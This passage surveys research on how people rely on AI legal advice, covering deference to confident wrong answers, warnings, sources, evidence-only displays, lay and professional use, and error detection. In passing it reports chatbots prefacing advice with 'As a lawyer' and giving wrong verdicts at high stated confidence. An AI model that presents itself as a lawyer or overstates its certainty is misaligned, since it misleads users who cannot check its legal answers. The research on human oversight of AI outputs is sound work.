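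Another of their experiments gave people both a reward for each right answer and feedback after each problem. Performance improved, but people still did worse when the chatbot was wrong. In Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them*, Shaw says that rewards and feedback both reduced deference to the faulty chatbot but didn't eliminate it. The tenant already has a strong incentive, since she could lose her case, but people seldom get such prompt feedback on legal answers.

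### Warning people about a particular weakness

A general reminder to verify does not specify what to look for. Scientific American describes a study in which Boston University researchers tried more specific warnings. They warned students that ChatGPT tends to summarise academic sources inaccurately and performs poorly on complex maths, then had them use it for related tasks. Students who read the warning about summaries were significantly more likely to verify the chatbot's summaries. The warning about maths had no significant effect, and few students checked the maths at all.

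Some students said they already trusted AI to do maths. Others blamed the time limit, which the researchers had included to imitate real deadlines. Chi B. Vu, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that awareness alone isn't enough, because competing pressures and trust in AI's ability at certain tasks overrode the message. The reported result is also about how often students checked, and a person can check an answer without finding its errors.

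A warning that chatbots invent cases would probably lead more people to look up the cases in a legal answer. It would not help the tenant, whose AI cited a real rule, and it might reassure her once she found the rule where the AI said it would be. She would need a warning that an AI can quote a rule correctly but overlook a fact that matters under that rule. Even with that warning, she would still have to work out which fact the AI had overlooked.

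### Explanations, sources and contradictions

The evidence is more favourable for links to sources. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) first watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer factual questions, including legal ones such as whether it is illegal to collect rainwater in Colorado. Participants looked for sources to confirm the details and treated contradictions in an explanation as a sign that the answer was unreliable.

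The researchers then ran a preregistered experiment in which 308 people answered difficult questions with help from a fictional model called Theta. They had prepared Theta's responses in advance with real AI products so they could vary whether the answer was right, whether it included an explanation, and whether it included clickable links. Every participant saw a mixture of these versions.

| Added to the answer | When the answer was right | When the answer was wrong |
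|---|---|---|
| Explanation | People relied on it more | People relied on it more |
| Sources | People relied on it more, though the effect was smaller than for explanations | People relied on it less |

Explanations made people more willing to accept an answer whether it was right or wrong, while sources helped them tell the difference. Both made people more confident in their final answers and less likely to want to ask a follow-up question, so even a useful source may lead someone to stop checking early.

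People relied less on a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself than when the explanation was consistent or missing. Kim and colleagues used contradictions that the AI products had produced naturally, rather than inserting them at random, so the contradictory explanations may have differed from the others in other ways that made people suspicious. The finding fits the preliminary experiment by Recchia and colleagues. But the faulty hearsay answer gives a consistent explanation and a genuine source, and in Kim and colleagues' experiment both explanations and sources made people more confident.

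How much a source helps depends on what it contains. Someone who follows a link to Colorado's rules on rainwater may find her answer in a single sentence, but a link to Rule 801(c) would not settle the tenant's question.

### Showing the evidence without the verdict

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested the effect of showing people the evidence an AI found but not its conclusion. They asked people recruited through Prolific to judge whether sentences written by Gemini were factually accurate. They built an AI assistant that split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence by how often the verdicts agreed.

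The AI was right on 87.7% of all 1,918 sentences, while individual people, who could search the web themselves, were right 75.1% of the time. On the 280 sentences with the lowest confidence, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time, and a majority vote of people was right 71.3% of the time. The researchers therefore tested which kind of help worked best on those 280 sentences by comparing ten separate groups, averaging 72 people each. One group had no help, and each of the others saw a different selection from the AI's output.

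| What people saw | Accuracy when the AI's verdict was right | Accuracy when the AI's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than with no help |

The full output raised people's accuracy most when the AI was right and lowered it most when the AI was wrong, so it did not significantly improve overall accuracy. Search results and quotations on their own improved overall accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3% (p = 0.023). They were the only form of help that made people significantly more accurate when the AI was right without making them less accurate when it was wrong.

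The paper's abstract contrasts evidence with the AI's explanations, confidence and labels, but the detailed results don't show that a verdict alone is harmful. When the AI was wrong, people who saw only its verdict were not significantly less accurate than people who had no help. Participants relied too much on the AI when the verdict came with a confidence score, or with quotations and reasoning. People did significantly better with evidence alone than with the verdict and a confidence score (p = 0.043). They also did better with evidence alone than with a pair of opposing arguments (p = 0.003), which neither helped people when the AI was right nor harmed them when it was wrong. Jain and colleagues suspect that some participants ignored the opposing arguments, which contained twice as much text as any other version.

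The override condition explains why it mattered which sentences people judged. When shown the evidence, people reached the opposite conclusion from the AI on 64.0% of its wrong verdicts and 20.7% of its right ones, a ratio of 3.1. On the 280 doubtful sentences, the odds that the AI was right were about 1.5 to 1, below that ratio, so people could improve on it. Over all 1,918 sentences the odds were about 7 to 1, well above it, so people with the same ratio would have made the results worse by overruling the AI. The researchers could direct people to the doubtful sentences because they had a reliable measure of the AI's confidence, whereas the tenant can judge its confidence only from the tone of one reply.

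Jain and colleagues reached 91.3% accuracy by using the AI's verdict where it was confident and a majority vote of people given evidence where it was not. The AI alone scored 87.7%, and the same arrangement with unaided people scored 89.3%. But the unaided judgments came from an earlier round, so some of the two-point difference may reflect practice. By a later round, unaided people's accuracy on the full set had risen to 82.7%. Evidence no longer helped them significantly on the doubtful sentences, and seeing the AI's full output with its confidence score made them less accurate (p = 0.004). Most people with a legal problem have had little practice at checking legal answers, so the earlier results are probably a better guide to how evidence would affect them.

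Two follow-up studies had people choose from the AI's most likely answers. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), people saw two candidate answers, each with a brief explanation, on questions where the AI had low confidence. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, close to the AI's 37.7%. It rose by 17.4 points where the AI's suggestions were right, and by a statistically non-significant 5.3 points where the AI was wrong. Xu and colleagues conclude that people gained mostly by adopting correct suggestions, which they could have done by deferring to the AI.

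The more recent study found that help from the AI made people less accurate on questions the AI got wrong. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, showed people up to three candidate answers in random order, with a rationale for each and no indication of which one the model preferred. On questions the model got wrong, a vote of three people was right 36.7% of the time without help and 20.6% with the candidate answers. On questions it got right, the vote became 7.3 percentage points more accurate with them. Overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5% to 61.7%.

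People often missed the right answer even when it was on the list. When the model's preferred candidate was wrong and another was right, only 11% of people who chose from the list picked the right one on one of two question sets, and 16% on the other. Shi and colleagues did not assign people to the conditions at random, so other differences between the groups may have contributed. Still, the result is a reason for caution about listing rival answers, and about how far the gain from reading paired arguments in Recchia and colleagues' preliminary experiment would extend to other tasks.

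### Which findings carry over to applying law

None of these trials was designed to test whether people can detect a misapplied rule of law, so any conclusion about the tenant depends on how similar the trials' tasks are to the tenant's.

The tendency to follow confident wrong answers probably carries over to legal questions. People in Shaw and Nave's experiment could have found the error with a few seconds of arithmetic, while the tenant would need knowledge she does not have. Her wrong answer is also similarly tempting, because "he said it outside court, so it is hearsay" matches what most people have picked up about the rule.

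Explanations probably also make legal answers more persuasive, whether or not the answers are right. Kim and colleagues found this effect with factual questions, and Jain and colleagues found a similar one when they showed people the AI's reasoning and verdict. Chatbots explain their legal answers by default, and a layperson is less likely to spot a flaw in a legal explanation than in one about everyday facts.

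Sources should also help the tenant catch a misstated rule, which they could compare with the text behind the link, as people in the study by Jain and colleagues could compare a factual claim with a quotation. How much sources help with an error in applying a rule depends on what the AI retrieves. If it retrieves only definitions of hearsay, hiding the verdict will not supply the missing information. But it may also retrieve a page that undermines its conclusion. Jain and colleagues suggest that the evidence behind a wrong verdict may still have been useful and even correct.

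Suppose the tenant's AI had retrieved both the hearsay rule and the law school page on remarks offered for their effect on the listener. If she read the page beneath a paragraph explaining why her neighbour's remark is hearsay, it would look like an exception that did not apply to her. Without that paragraph, she would have to decide for herself which text described her case. She might choose wrongly, but she would be judging the law instead of the AI's confidence. A legal version of the experiment could test this by randomly assigning people to see the sources with or without the AI's answer, on questions where the AI had quoted the right rule but misapplied it.

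## Members of the public with AI legal advice

A tenant with a real dispute decides for herself how much to check an AI's answer, without an experimenter asking her to spend 20 minutes on research or to say how sure she is. She may check it thoroughly, skim it, or act on it at once, depending partly on how convincing it seems. Laypeople appear to find AI legal advice at least as convincing as a lawyer's.

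### Advice from an unnamed source

In *Objection Overruled!*, Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2025) asked people in the UK to rate legal advice from ChatGPT-4o and from lawyers. They prepared 18 short problems, six each on traffic, planning and property law, inspired by questions posted on a Reddit forum. ChatGPT answered all 18, and three lawyers each answered the six in their own field. Participants, recruited through Prolific, read nine answers from ChatGPT and nine from lawyers. They rated their agreement, on a scale from 1 to 9, that they would feel confident acting on the advice.

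In the first experiment, half of the 100 participants saw a line above each answer showing whether an AI or a lawyer had written it, and the other half weren't shown the source. The second experiment repeated the hidden-source condition with 78 new people.

| | AI's advice | Lawyers' advice | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, source hidden | 7.23 | 6.74 | 0.55 (p < 0.001) |
| First experiment, source shown | 7.42 | 7.30 | 0.15 (p = 0.28) |
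| Second experiment, source hidden | 7.08 | 6.82 | 0.37 (p = 0.002) |

The effect size is the average gap between a person's two ratings, divided by the standard deviation of those gaps. If the gaps follow a bell curve, about 71% of people in the first hidden-source group and about 64% in the second rated the AI's advice higher on average. But the average gap was at most half a point on a nine-point scale, and people were fairly willing to act on both kinds of advice.

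People who could see the source rated the AI's and the lawyers' answers about equally, mainly because they rated the lawyers' answers higher than people who couldn't see it did. Schneiders and colleagues suggest that they may have felt they ought to trust a lawyer more. The evidence that naming the source changed the gap between the ratings is weak (p = 0.04, and the data are only about 1.6 times as likely if naming the source had an effect as if it had none). Still, there was no sign that people were more cautious about advice when they knew it came from an AI.

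In the third experiment, 110 other people guessed who had written each answer. Given one answer from a lawyer and one from ChatGPT, they would have picked out the lawyer's 59% of the time on average, compared with 50% by chance (p < 0.001). People in the earlier experiments may therefore have had some idea of the source and preferred the AI's advice anyway. However, ChatGPT began three of its answers with phrases such as "As a lawyer", which the researchers removed only for the third experiment. Those phrases may have raised its ratings in the first two.

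These results do not show overreliance, because nobody checked whether the advice was right. The ratings measure first impressions of advice about someone else's problem, since half the participants finished in under 15 minutes, or less than 45 seconds per case.

In one of the published problems, a homeowner wrote that the council had refused permission for a coloured metal fence and insisted on plain timber. The AI cited two planning statutes and advised complying with the council. The lawyer replied that a fence normally needs no planning permission if it meets certain requirements, which limit its height but not its colour or material. Exceptions include conservation areas and listed buildings. Someone who acted on the AI's answer might give up a fence they were entitled to build.

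### Why the AI's advice may have seemed better

Schneiders and colleagues suggest that people may have preferred the AI's advice because they mistook complexity for quality, though they do not claim to know the reason. The AI's answers averaged 72 on Lix, a readability score that rises with sentence length and the share of long words, while the lawyers' answers averaged 57. On the usual scale, 72 counts as "very difficult" to read and 57 as "difficult".

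The researchers left the wording as it was to keep the advice realistic, so they could not separate the effect of complexity from that of length, tone or content. The AI's answers averaged 124 words and the lawyers' 170. The lawyers also hedged more. One told a tenant whose landlord had agreed to a dog, despite a "no pets" clause, that one of her arguments was "a hard argument to make". The researchers point out that lawyers have to worry about their reputations and negligence claims, while AI models often sound overconfident. Participants may have liked the AI's confidence and put up with its long words. The gap may also reflect how the three lawyers write, since there was only one per field.

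Researchers could test whether complexity makes advice more convincing by giving people the same advice in plain and in complex wording. If it does, people will be most willing to act on the answers they find hardest to check.

### What Reddit users do before they act

To see how people treat AI advice about their own problems, Owens and colleagues collected posts dated January 2023 to January 2026 from three legal forums and three AI forums on Reddit. A keyword search found 10,289 candidates, and an AI model flagged those that might describe real use. Two of the researchers reviewed the flagged posts, removed duplicates and kept 153 first-person accounts. They coded each account for features such as the area of law, the AI's role, any checking and the reported outcome.

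The researchers counted an answer as independently verified if the poster had compared it with another model's answer, an authoritative legal source or a professional's view. Posters reported doing this in 17.3% of accounts. Fifteen posters, or 9.8%, had compared answers from different models, and one described making the models "argue with each other". If the researchers counted all fifteen as verifying, about a dozen posters verified an answer solely through legal sources or professionals.

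In 30 accounts (19.6%), the poster asked the forum to assess the AI's advice while the replies could still affect what they did. The researchers counted these requests separately from independent verification, so the two percentages cannot be added.

Most posters mentioned neither kind of check. Because some may have checked without saying so, Owens and colleagues treat their figures as a lower limit on how many people verify. The sample also includes only people who chose to describe their experience in public, and they may have been more likely to do so if it went well.

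Owens and colleagues argue that people without legal training cannot judge whether AI legal advice is correct, so they judge whether it seems likely to work. Posters found it credible when it was specific and read like a lawyer's, when several models agreed, or when it reassured them. In 77% of the accounts, the AI had drafted documents, and some posters valued the formal tone because a landlord or employer took them seriously for the first time. One landlord waived a fee minutes after receiving such a letter, but that does not show whether the letter was right about the law.

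An opposing lawyer is more likely than an unrepresented person to notice a bad argument. Posters reported a favourable outcome in 50% of disputes with an unrepresented person, but in 25.8% of those with a represented one. These groups contained only 18 and 31 accounts, and people may hire lawyers for harder disputes, so this is weak evidence that opposing lawyers expose faulty advice.

About 13% of the accounts mentioned invented or incorrect law or citations. One person nearly failed to serve court papers on a defendant because the AI had made up the court's address. Posters could report only the errors they had found, and they might never notice a misapplied rule like the one in the faulty hearsay answer.

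Asking other people could reveal such an error, since a stranger might know that a remark offered to show notice is not hearsay. Whether it does depends largely on where the tenant asks. Owens and colleagues had an AI model classify the replies and checked a sample of its classifications against human coding.

| Share of human replies | Legal forums | AI forums |
|---|---|---|
| Substantive discussion | 65.9% | 11.3% |
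| Sceptical | 9.7% | 8.5% |
| Supportive | 1.5% | 12.3% |
| Questioning whether the post was genuine | 0.4% | 8.1% |

The AI forums received about 95% of all human replies. Someone who posts there may get plenty of attention but little discussion of the law, and may mistake encouragement for confirmation.

### What people fear and what they do

People know that AI can get the law wrong. *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 488 Germans, using quotas for age, gender and education. Respondents read a story in which a tenant with foul tap water and her landlord both ask an AI for advice and later settle with the help of another AI at the court. They then described the risks and benefits in their own words.

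The researchers found 17 kinds of risk in what people wrote about using AI for legal advice. The most common was that the AI would make mistakes, followed by gaps in its legal knowledge and the lack of a human element such as empathy. Some respondents worried that users would describe their situation incompletely or one-sidedly. Others worried that users would trust AI too much, and one wrote of people who "rely too heavily on the statements made by AI". The most common benefits were help with procedures and documents, saving time, and saving money.

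Despite these fears, respondents leaned slightly towards agreeing that the benefits of AI legal advice outweighed its risks, with an average score of 3.29 on a five-point scale. People who thought AI was fair were more favourable, while knowledge and use of AI made no significant difference.

The best evidence on actual use is a survey of 3,287 people in the UK from December 2025 and January 2026. *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs* reports the results, which the legal charity JUSTICE gathered with the Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group. Of the 1,428 people who had been in a legal dispute in the previous two years, 233 (16.3%) had asked a chatbot for help. Only 6% of those 233 had relied on the chatbot alone. On average, they used 3.7 sources of help, including friends, search engines and government websites, while everyone else used 1.9.

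The British figures don't necessarily contradict the lack of checking on Reddit, because the two studies measured different things. Someone who talks to a friend, reads a government website and then asks a chatbot has used three sources but may not have compared them. JUSTICE did not report whether people compared the answers or what they did when sources disagreed. In some of the conversations that people shared, clients instead used the chatbot to check whether their solicitor had acted properly. One of these clients had learned that the solicitor had used Google Maps to verify a building's height.

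These studies involved different people in different countries, so they cannot show that individuals act against their own stated caution. People can also be cautious about AI and still rely on it. A tenant may know that AI makes mistakes but be unable to tell whether a particular answer contains one. If she believes the AI is usually right, she may act on the answer despite her doubts, much as a participant in Recchia and colleagues' main experiment leaned towards an answer they could not verify.

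### When the alternative is no lawyer

The case for AI legal advice rests largely on what people would do without it. Owens and colleagues recount that a 2012 law in England and Wales removed or restricted legal aid for many housing, welfare and family cases, and that some areas now have no provider of legally aided advice. For someone who cannot get such advice, an AI that is right most of the time may be much better than guessing. One respondent to the German survey supported AI legal advice because it helps "people who cannot afford a lawyer".

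The British survey supports part of this argument. Only 33.9% of chatbot users had consulted a solicitor about their dispute, compared with 44.6% of non-users, so about two-thirds were not using a chatbot in place of a solicitor they were already consulting. But nearly all of them had some other source of help. Chatbot users were also more likely than non-users to be young, male and employed. In JUSTICE's *One in six people with a legal problem turning to AI* (2026), Ellen Lefley, the charity's deputy legal director, warns that AI is not helping "the most excluded or marginalised".

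Access to advice also matters less if it does not lead to a better result. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) examined about 2.8 million civil cases filed in US federal courts. The share brought by people without a lawyer rose from 11.33% before the release of ChatGPT to 16.94% afterwards. The number of cases brought with a lawyer fell by only about 3%, so there is little sign that these plaintiffs were replacing their lawyers with AI.

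In a smaller set of civil rights and statutory cases, Cohen-Sasson used features of the writing to flag complaints that an AI had probably helped draft. The flagged complaints cited more authorities but were no more likely to win, and judges dismissed 61.1% of them, compared with 53.6% of the others. Some self-represented litigants have cited cases that an AI invented, but a complaint with genuine citations can also fail because the claim has no legal basis.

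The higher dismissal rate does not prove that AI made the complaints worse. AI may have enabled people with weak claims to sue when they would otherwise have given up, or people who use it may differ in other ways. The detection method can also mislabel complaints. Still, the figures cast doubt on the idea that being able to produce a professional-looking complaint gives someone the main benefit of having a lawyer.

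Whether imperfect advice is better than none also depends on what the person would have done without it. If the tenant would have abandoned a good claim anyway, an AI that wrongly tells her to abandon it leaves her no worse off. If it wrongly encourages her to sue, she may lose time and money. The faulty hearsay answer could be worse than no advice, because without it she might have repeated the neighbour's remark and let the judge decide whether to admit it.

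The need for access is therefore a good reason to let her use the AI, but it does not make the AI's answer more reliable. In the UK survey, chatbot users were somewhat more likely than others to have contacted Citizens Advice (a network of advice charities) or a legal helpline, so some of them can have a person with relevant training judge the legal point. JUSTICE mentions anecdotal reports that advice services are struggling with the volume of AI-generated documents people bring them. The tenant could spare an adviser that reading by explaining what the neighbour said and what she wants to prove, then asking whether she may repeat the neighbour's statement in court. She will also get a more independent opinion if she doesn't mention the AI's conclusion until the adviser has answered.

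## Law students, lawyers and judges working with AI

An adviser who hears the tenant's question may well ask an AI too. If the AI replies that the neighbour's remark is hearsay, she is better placed than the tenant to doubt the answer, because anyone who has studied evidence law knows to ask what a party wants a statement to prove. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026), a critique of how researchers test legal AI, argues that lawyers can adjust how far they rely on an AI's output, while people without a lawyer are less able to. People without a lawyer are also more likely to phrase a question in a way that misleads the AI, and to believe a wrong answer if it matches a folk theory of the law they already hold.

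That argument assumes that lawyers use their knowledge to check what the AI tells them. Most experiments so far have instead measured how good the work is and how long it takes.

### How much lawyers use AI

In a 2026 LexisNexis survey of 543 UK legal professionals, 94% said they use AI for legal work, 74% at least once a week and 34% every day, according to the legal news site Legal Cheek. The most common use was legal research (69%), followed by summarising documents (62%). One in ten respondents, and 15% of those at large firms, said they depend on AI in their work.

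In the same survey, 83% of respondents were concerned about lawyers relying on inaccurate or fabricated information, up from 57% at the start of 2024, and 52% were wary of lawyers becoming too reliant on AI. People can worry about AI and still use it, like the Germans who feared errors but still leaned towards AI legal advice.

LexisNexis sells AI research tools to lawyers, which is a reason for caution about its figures. It found that 81% feel more comfortable with AI grounded in legal sources, which is how it markets its own product, but that product still hallucinated in the Stanford-led tests. The figure for dependence is also weak evidence of whether lawyers defer to AI. A lawyer can depend on a search tool every day and still read every case it finds, while another who doesn't consider himself dependent may accept whatever summary he is given.

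### Better work, with mixed effects on accuracy

Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, has co-authored a series of experiments on law students who work with AI. The first, *AI Assistance in Legal Analysis* (Choi and Schwarcz, 2023), compared students' performance on law school exams with and without help from GPT-4. The help significantly improved their answers to simple multiple-choice questions but not to complex essay questions, and its effect depended heavily on how strong the student already was. *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) reports a randomised trial with realistic legal tasks. GPT-4 made students much faster but improved the quality of their analysis only slightly and inconsistently.

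Newer tools improved the quality of the work more. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026), first released as a working paper in March 2025, tested two of them in a trial. OpenAI's o1-preview is a model that reasons at length before it answers. Vincent AI is a legal research product that retrieves documents from a database and bases its answers on them. Two law firms and the universities of Minnesota and Michigan paid for the trial, and the makers of both tools gave the students free access.

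The 127 participants, all law students at the two universities, each completed six assignments of the kind that junior lawyers receive, such as an email to a client, a memo or an analysis of a complaint. *New Research from Michigan Law Professors Supports Real-World Value of AI* (Needham, 2025) explains that every student did two assignments without AI, two with o1-preview and two with Vincent, assigned at random. The researchers graded the work for accuracy, analysis, organisation, clarity and professionalism. LawNext's *Another new study of legal AI shows some models can significantly improve* (2025) gives these results from the working paper.

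| Compared with working without AI | o1-preview | Vincent AI |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement in quality, on four of the six assignments | About 10% to 28% | 8% to 15% |
| Time saved, on five of the six assignments | 12% to 28% | 14% to 37% |
| Hallucinations in the finished work | 11 | 3 |

Neither tool improved the drafting of a non-disclosure agreement, the only assignment that did not concern a dispute. In the other assignments, much of the improvement was in clarity, organisation and professionalism, though o1-preview also deepened the analysis in three of them. The evidence on accuracy was mixed, with the clearest gain when students used o1-preview to analyse a single document they had in front of them and could check a claim by rereading a few pages.

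Legal work becomes harder to review when AI improves the writing more than the accuracy. A supervising lawyer may have learned to treat a disorganised memo as a sign that its author did not understand the law. If AI tidies every memo, she loses that sign and has to check the law in each one.

The number of hallucinations in students' work is this trial's closest measure of how well they checked it. Work done with Vincent contained 3, about as many as work done without AI, and work done with o1-preview contained 11. If all 127 students finished two assignments with each tool, 11 hallucinations amount to roughly four per 100 assignments. Even if the two tools were equally prone to hallucinations, 14 of them would split at least this unevenly about 6% of the time, so the difference between the tools is suggestive at best.

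These are also only the inventions left in the finished work. The students would have caught about 8% of them if o1-preview produced 12 and they removed one, but 90% if it produced 110 and they removed 99. Without the number they removed, nobody can calculate *c*, the share of the AI's errors that they caught.

### Taking the AI away

A later trial, *Artificial Intelligence and Human Legal Reasoning* (2026), tested whether lawyers who merely adopt an AI's summary of the law struggle when they have to use that law on their own. Schwarcz and Minnesota colleagues Nicholas Bednar, David Cleveland and Allan Erbsen registered in advance their prediction that students who began with AI would do worse after losing access to it.

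About 100 second- and third-year law students took part in the study. Their tasks concerned an obscure subject, servitudes on personal property, which are restrictions that bind later owners of a movable thing. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, by a consultant who had commented on a draft of the paper, describes the tasks.

| Task | Time allowed | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
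| Write a memo stating the rule, based on five sources | 75 minutes | Gemini 2.5 Pro | No AI |
| Answer six multiple-choice questions without any materials | 10 minutes | No AI | No AI |
| Apply the rule to a client's problem, with the first memo at hand | 60 minutes | No AI | No AI |
| Revise the second memo | 20 minutes | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro |

The researchers told the AI group how to use the model. Schwarcz explains in *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, an American Arbitration Association podcast episode, that students uploaded the sources and asked Gemini to derive the rule. The researchers then told them to read the sources themselves, check the model's output against them and ask follow-up questions about anything unclear. The trial therefore tested AI combined with instructions to verify, which many practicing lawyers may not follow.

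Students who used AI wrote first memos that were 50% to 70% better and finished them more quickly, according to University of Minnesota Law School's *Research Insights*. The average student ranked at the 25th percentile for quality without AI and the 71st with it, according to an article by the Indian law firm Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas. The groups did about equally well on the multiple-choice test, with averages of 3.86 and 3.88 correct answers out of six. On the third task, when nobody had AI, the students who had used it earlier wrote better memos than the control group, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

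A reader of *Does AI degrade human comprehension and reasoning?* (2026), a post on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, objected that 75 minutes was too short for the control group to absorb the sources. One of the paper's authors replied that the packet was 12 pages and the assigned memo about 750 words. The team had tested the time limit beforehand, and the control group used 69.46 of the 75 minutes on average. He took this as a sign that the limit was adequate. But an average so close to the limit also fits the reader's objection, since many students must have used nearly all their time. The researchers could not tell how students divided their time between reading and writing.

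Schwarcz's explanation for the surprising result is that AI helped students understand the rule, and that this understanding carried over to the third task. He points out that the advantage on that task disappears once the analysis accounts for the quality of the first memo, as one would expect if a good grasp of the rule produced both good memos.

A less flattering explanation also fits these results. Students no longer had AI during the third task, but they did have their first memos, and the AI group's memos were much better, partly because Gemini had helped write them. A student with a clear, complete statement of the rule in front of her can apply it well without understanding the sources any better than her classmates. Her advantage would also disappear in an analysis that accounted for the quality of the memo.

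Only the multiple-choice test can separate these explanations, because students took it without any materials. It showed no advantage for the AI group, but six questions are a coarse measure, and with about 50 students in each group, the trial could have missed a real difference of up to roughly half a question. The trial is good evidence that a single guided AI task of at most 75 minutes did not damage students' understanding, but much weaker evidence that the task improved it.

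Even so, the third task tests whether people have reasons of their own for an answer, which Recchia and colleagues could not see in their participants' slider settings. Lange objected to complete deference because it may leave a person with no such reasons. These students could apply a rule that an AI had helped them state to new facts and answer counterarguments without asking the AI again. Copying its memo would not have been enough for that. The tenant would have to do much the same if the landlord's lawyer objected in court, but she has had none of the training that probably made it possible for the students.

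### Strong drafts that got worse

The result most relevant to deference came from the fourth task, in which students with weak memos tended to improve them by revising with Gemini, while some with strong memos made them worse. According to Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas, the lowest scorers gained nearly two points and the best memos lost as many as eight. GIPA's *The evidence underneath* instead describes the two-point gain as the average for everyone below the median. Either way, the gain and loss figures aren't comparable, because the first is a typical gain and the second is the largest loss.

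Schwarcz offers an explanation, which he calls speculative, for why good writers deferred too much to the AI. He suspects they were tired and short of time at the end of a demanding three-hour session with money at stake. He also thinks the AI made small wording changes that blurred the meaning, and that the students missed them because they already knew what they had meant to say.

A small edit could make a correct answer to the tenant's question wrong. Suppose a student has written, "The remark is not hearsay if the tenant offers it to show that the landlord had a warning." An AI asked to tighten the prose might return, "The remark is not hearsay, since it shows that the landlord had a warning." The second version drops the condition, though it reads more smoothly and seems to say the same thing. A lawyer who relied on it might also offer the remark to prove the rot, and lose the argument.

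Part of the narrowing could also be a statistical illusion. Every mark depends partly on luck, and the memos with the highest marks had, on average, good luck that would not repeat when graders marked a new version. If luck accounted for a fifth of the variation in marks, a memo that first scored 10 points above average would be expected to score only 8 points above it the second time, even if its quality had not changed. Likewise, a memo 10 points below average would appear to gain two points. Because everyone revised with AI, no comparison group shows how much of the narrowing would have happened without it.

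A better test would have half the students revise alone under the same time limit. Until someone runs that test, deferring too much to AI is only a plausible reason for the decline, and the researchers' advice to avoid AI when rushed or exhausted is based more on judgment than on proof.

### Catching errors

Neither of these two trials planted errors in the AI's output and counted how many the students found. The quality of the finished work can't replace that count, because a good AI will usually help someone produce better work than she could alone, whether she accepts every suggestion or tests each one and keeps only those that are sound.

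The same problem affects a more recent trial, on a task that courts handle in large numbers. When a company sues over a debt and the defendant never responds, the company can ask for a default judgment, and someone has to check whether its papers justify one. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports a randomised trial of an AI assistant built for this review. People who used the assistant were faster and more accurate, which the paper's authors believe may be a first for research on people and AI working together on a legal task.

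The assistant highlighted passages and cited the documents, so a reviewer could compare its claims with the file. This is easier than deciding whether a rule fits the facts, and it resembles the task in the Google DeepMind experiment, where quotations helped people judge factual claims. The trial's paper also summarises an earlier study consistent with this. *Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2024) tested 206 law students on legal complaints with AI highlighting or AI summaries. Highlighting cut their time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. Readers of a highlighted document still have the full text and can see what the AI passed over.

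Higher accuracy with an assistant does not by itself show that reviewers corrected its mistakes. If the assistant is right 90% of the time and reviewers working alone are right 80% of the time, reviewers can gain ten percentage points just by copying its answers.

Judges are experienced at weighing arguments, but they still have biases that make checking hard. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, lists studies that found confirmation bias among people in the legal system. It also lists studies of anchoring, in which a first figure or suggestion pulls later judgments towards it, and of the base-rate fallacy, in which people neglect how common something is. An AI's draft ruling could act as an anchor. Neglecting base rates may instead make someone defer too little, by giving a suspicious detail too much weight against an AI that is almost always right.

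This evidence does not include a reliable estimate of how often practising lawyers or judges catch AI errors. To measure that, researchers would have to give them AI memos, a known share of which contained an invented authority, a misstated rule or a misapplied rule, and report separately how often they accepted the sound memos and how often they caught each kind of error. Such a trial would be expensive. If one memo in 20 were faulty, as with an AI that is 95% accurate, a lawyer who read 20 memos would see only one error, and estimating the detection rate to within five percentage points would take nearly 400 lawyers. Planting errors in half the memos would make the trial cheaper, but it would also teach participants to be suspicious.

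The main experiment by Recchia and colleagues can't supply the missing evidence. Legal experience did not significantly predict how well participants did, but only ten had any, and they lived in the UK while the legal questions were about American law. An English solicitor's training would help with some of those questions, though American and English hearsay rules now differ a good deal.

### What expertise should change

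Swoopes, Gu and Glassman (2025), in *Interface Design to Support Legal Reading and Writing*, interviewed 22 legal professionals about tools designed to make AI errors easier to deal with. The tools are based on the idea that a user must first notice that the AI has made a choice that matters, and then have enough context to judge whether the choice is acceptable. Legal training helps with the second step. An evidence lawyer who stops to think about the faulty hearsay answer will see the error almost at once, because she already knows the rule and the distinction it depends on.

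She is also more likely to notice the problem, since she has learned to look for the purpose of a statement whether or not the answer mentions it. Schwarcz argues more broadly in the podcast that lawyers learn to ask follow-up questions, probe ambiguities, pose hypotheticals and demand counterarguments, and that these are the right skills for getting the best out of an AI. A lawyer might ask, "Would it still be hearsay if we only wanted to prove that he had been told?" The tenant could ask the same question, but she would need to know that it matters.

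The benefit depends on how close the question is to the lawyer's own field. John, Singh and Panachakel (2026), in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, audited chatbots on Indian contract law and measured how often they gave wrong verdicts while rating their confidence at 9 or 10 out of 10. The rate was 31.7% for Meta AI, 15.0% for Perplexity and 6.7% for ChatGPT. Meta AI often applied rules that an amendment had replaced. A contract lawyer in India would probably recognise an outdated rule, but a tax lawyer might miss it and be misled by the chatbot's stated confidence.

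Lawyers also have the most reason to ask an AI about the subjects they know least. Midwest Frontier AI advises that the person who knows the material best should check an AI's output, and should not be learning anything new from it. This is sensible advice for a summary of one's own report, but it is hard to follow in legal research, the most common use in the LexisNexis survey, because people usually do research to learn something they don't know.

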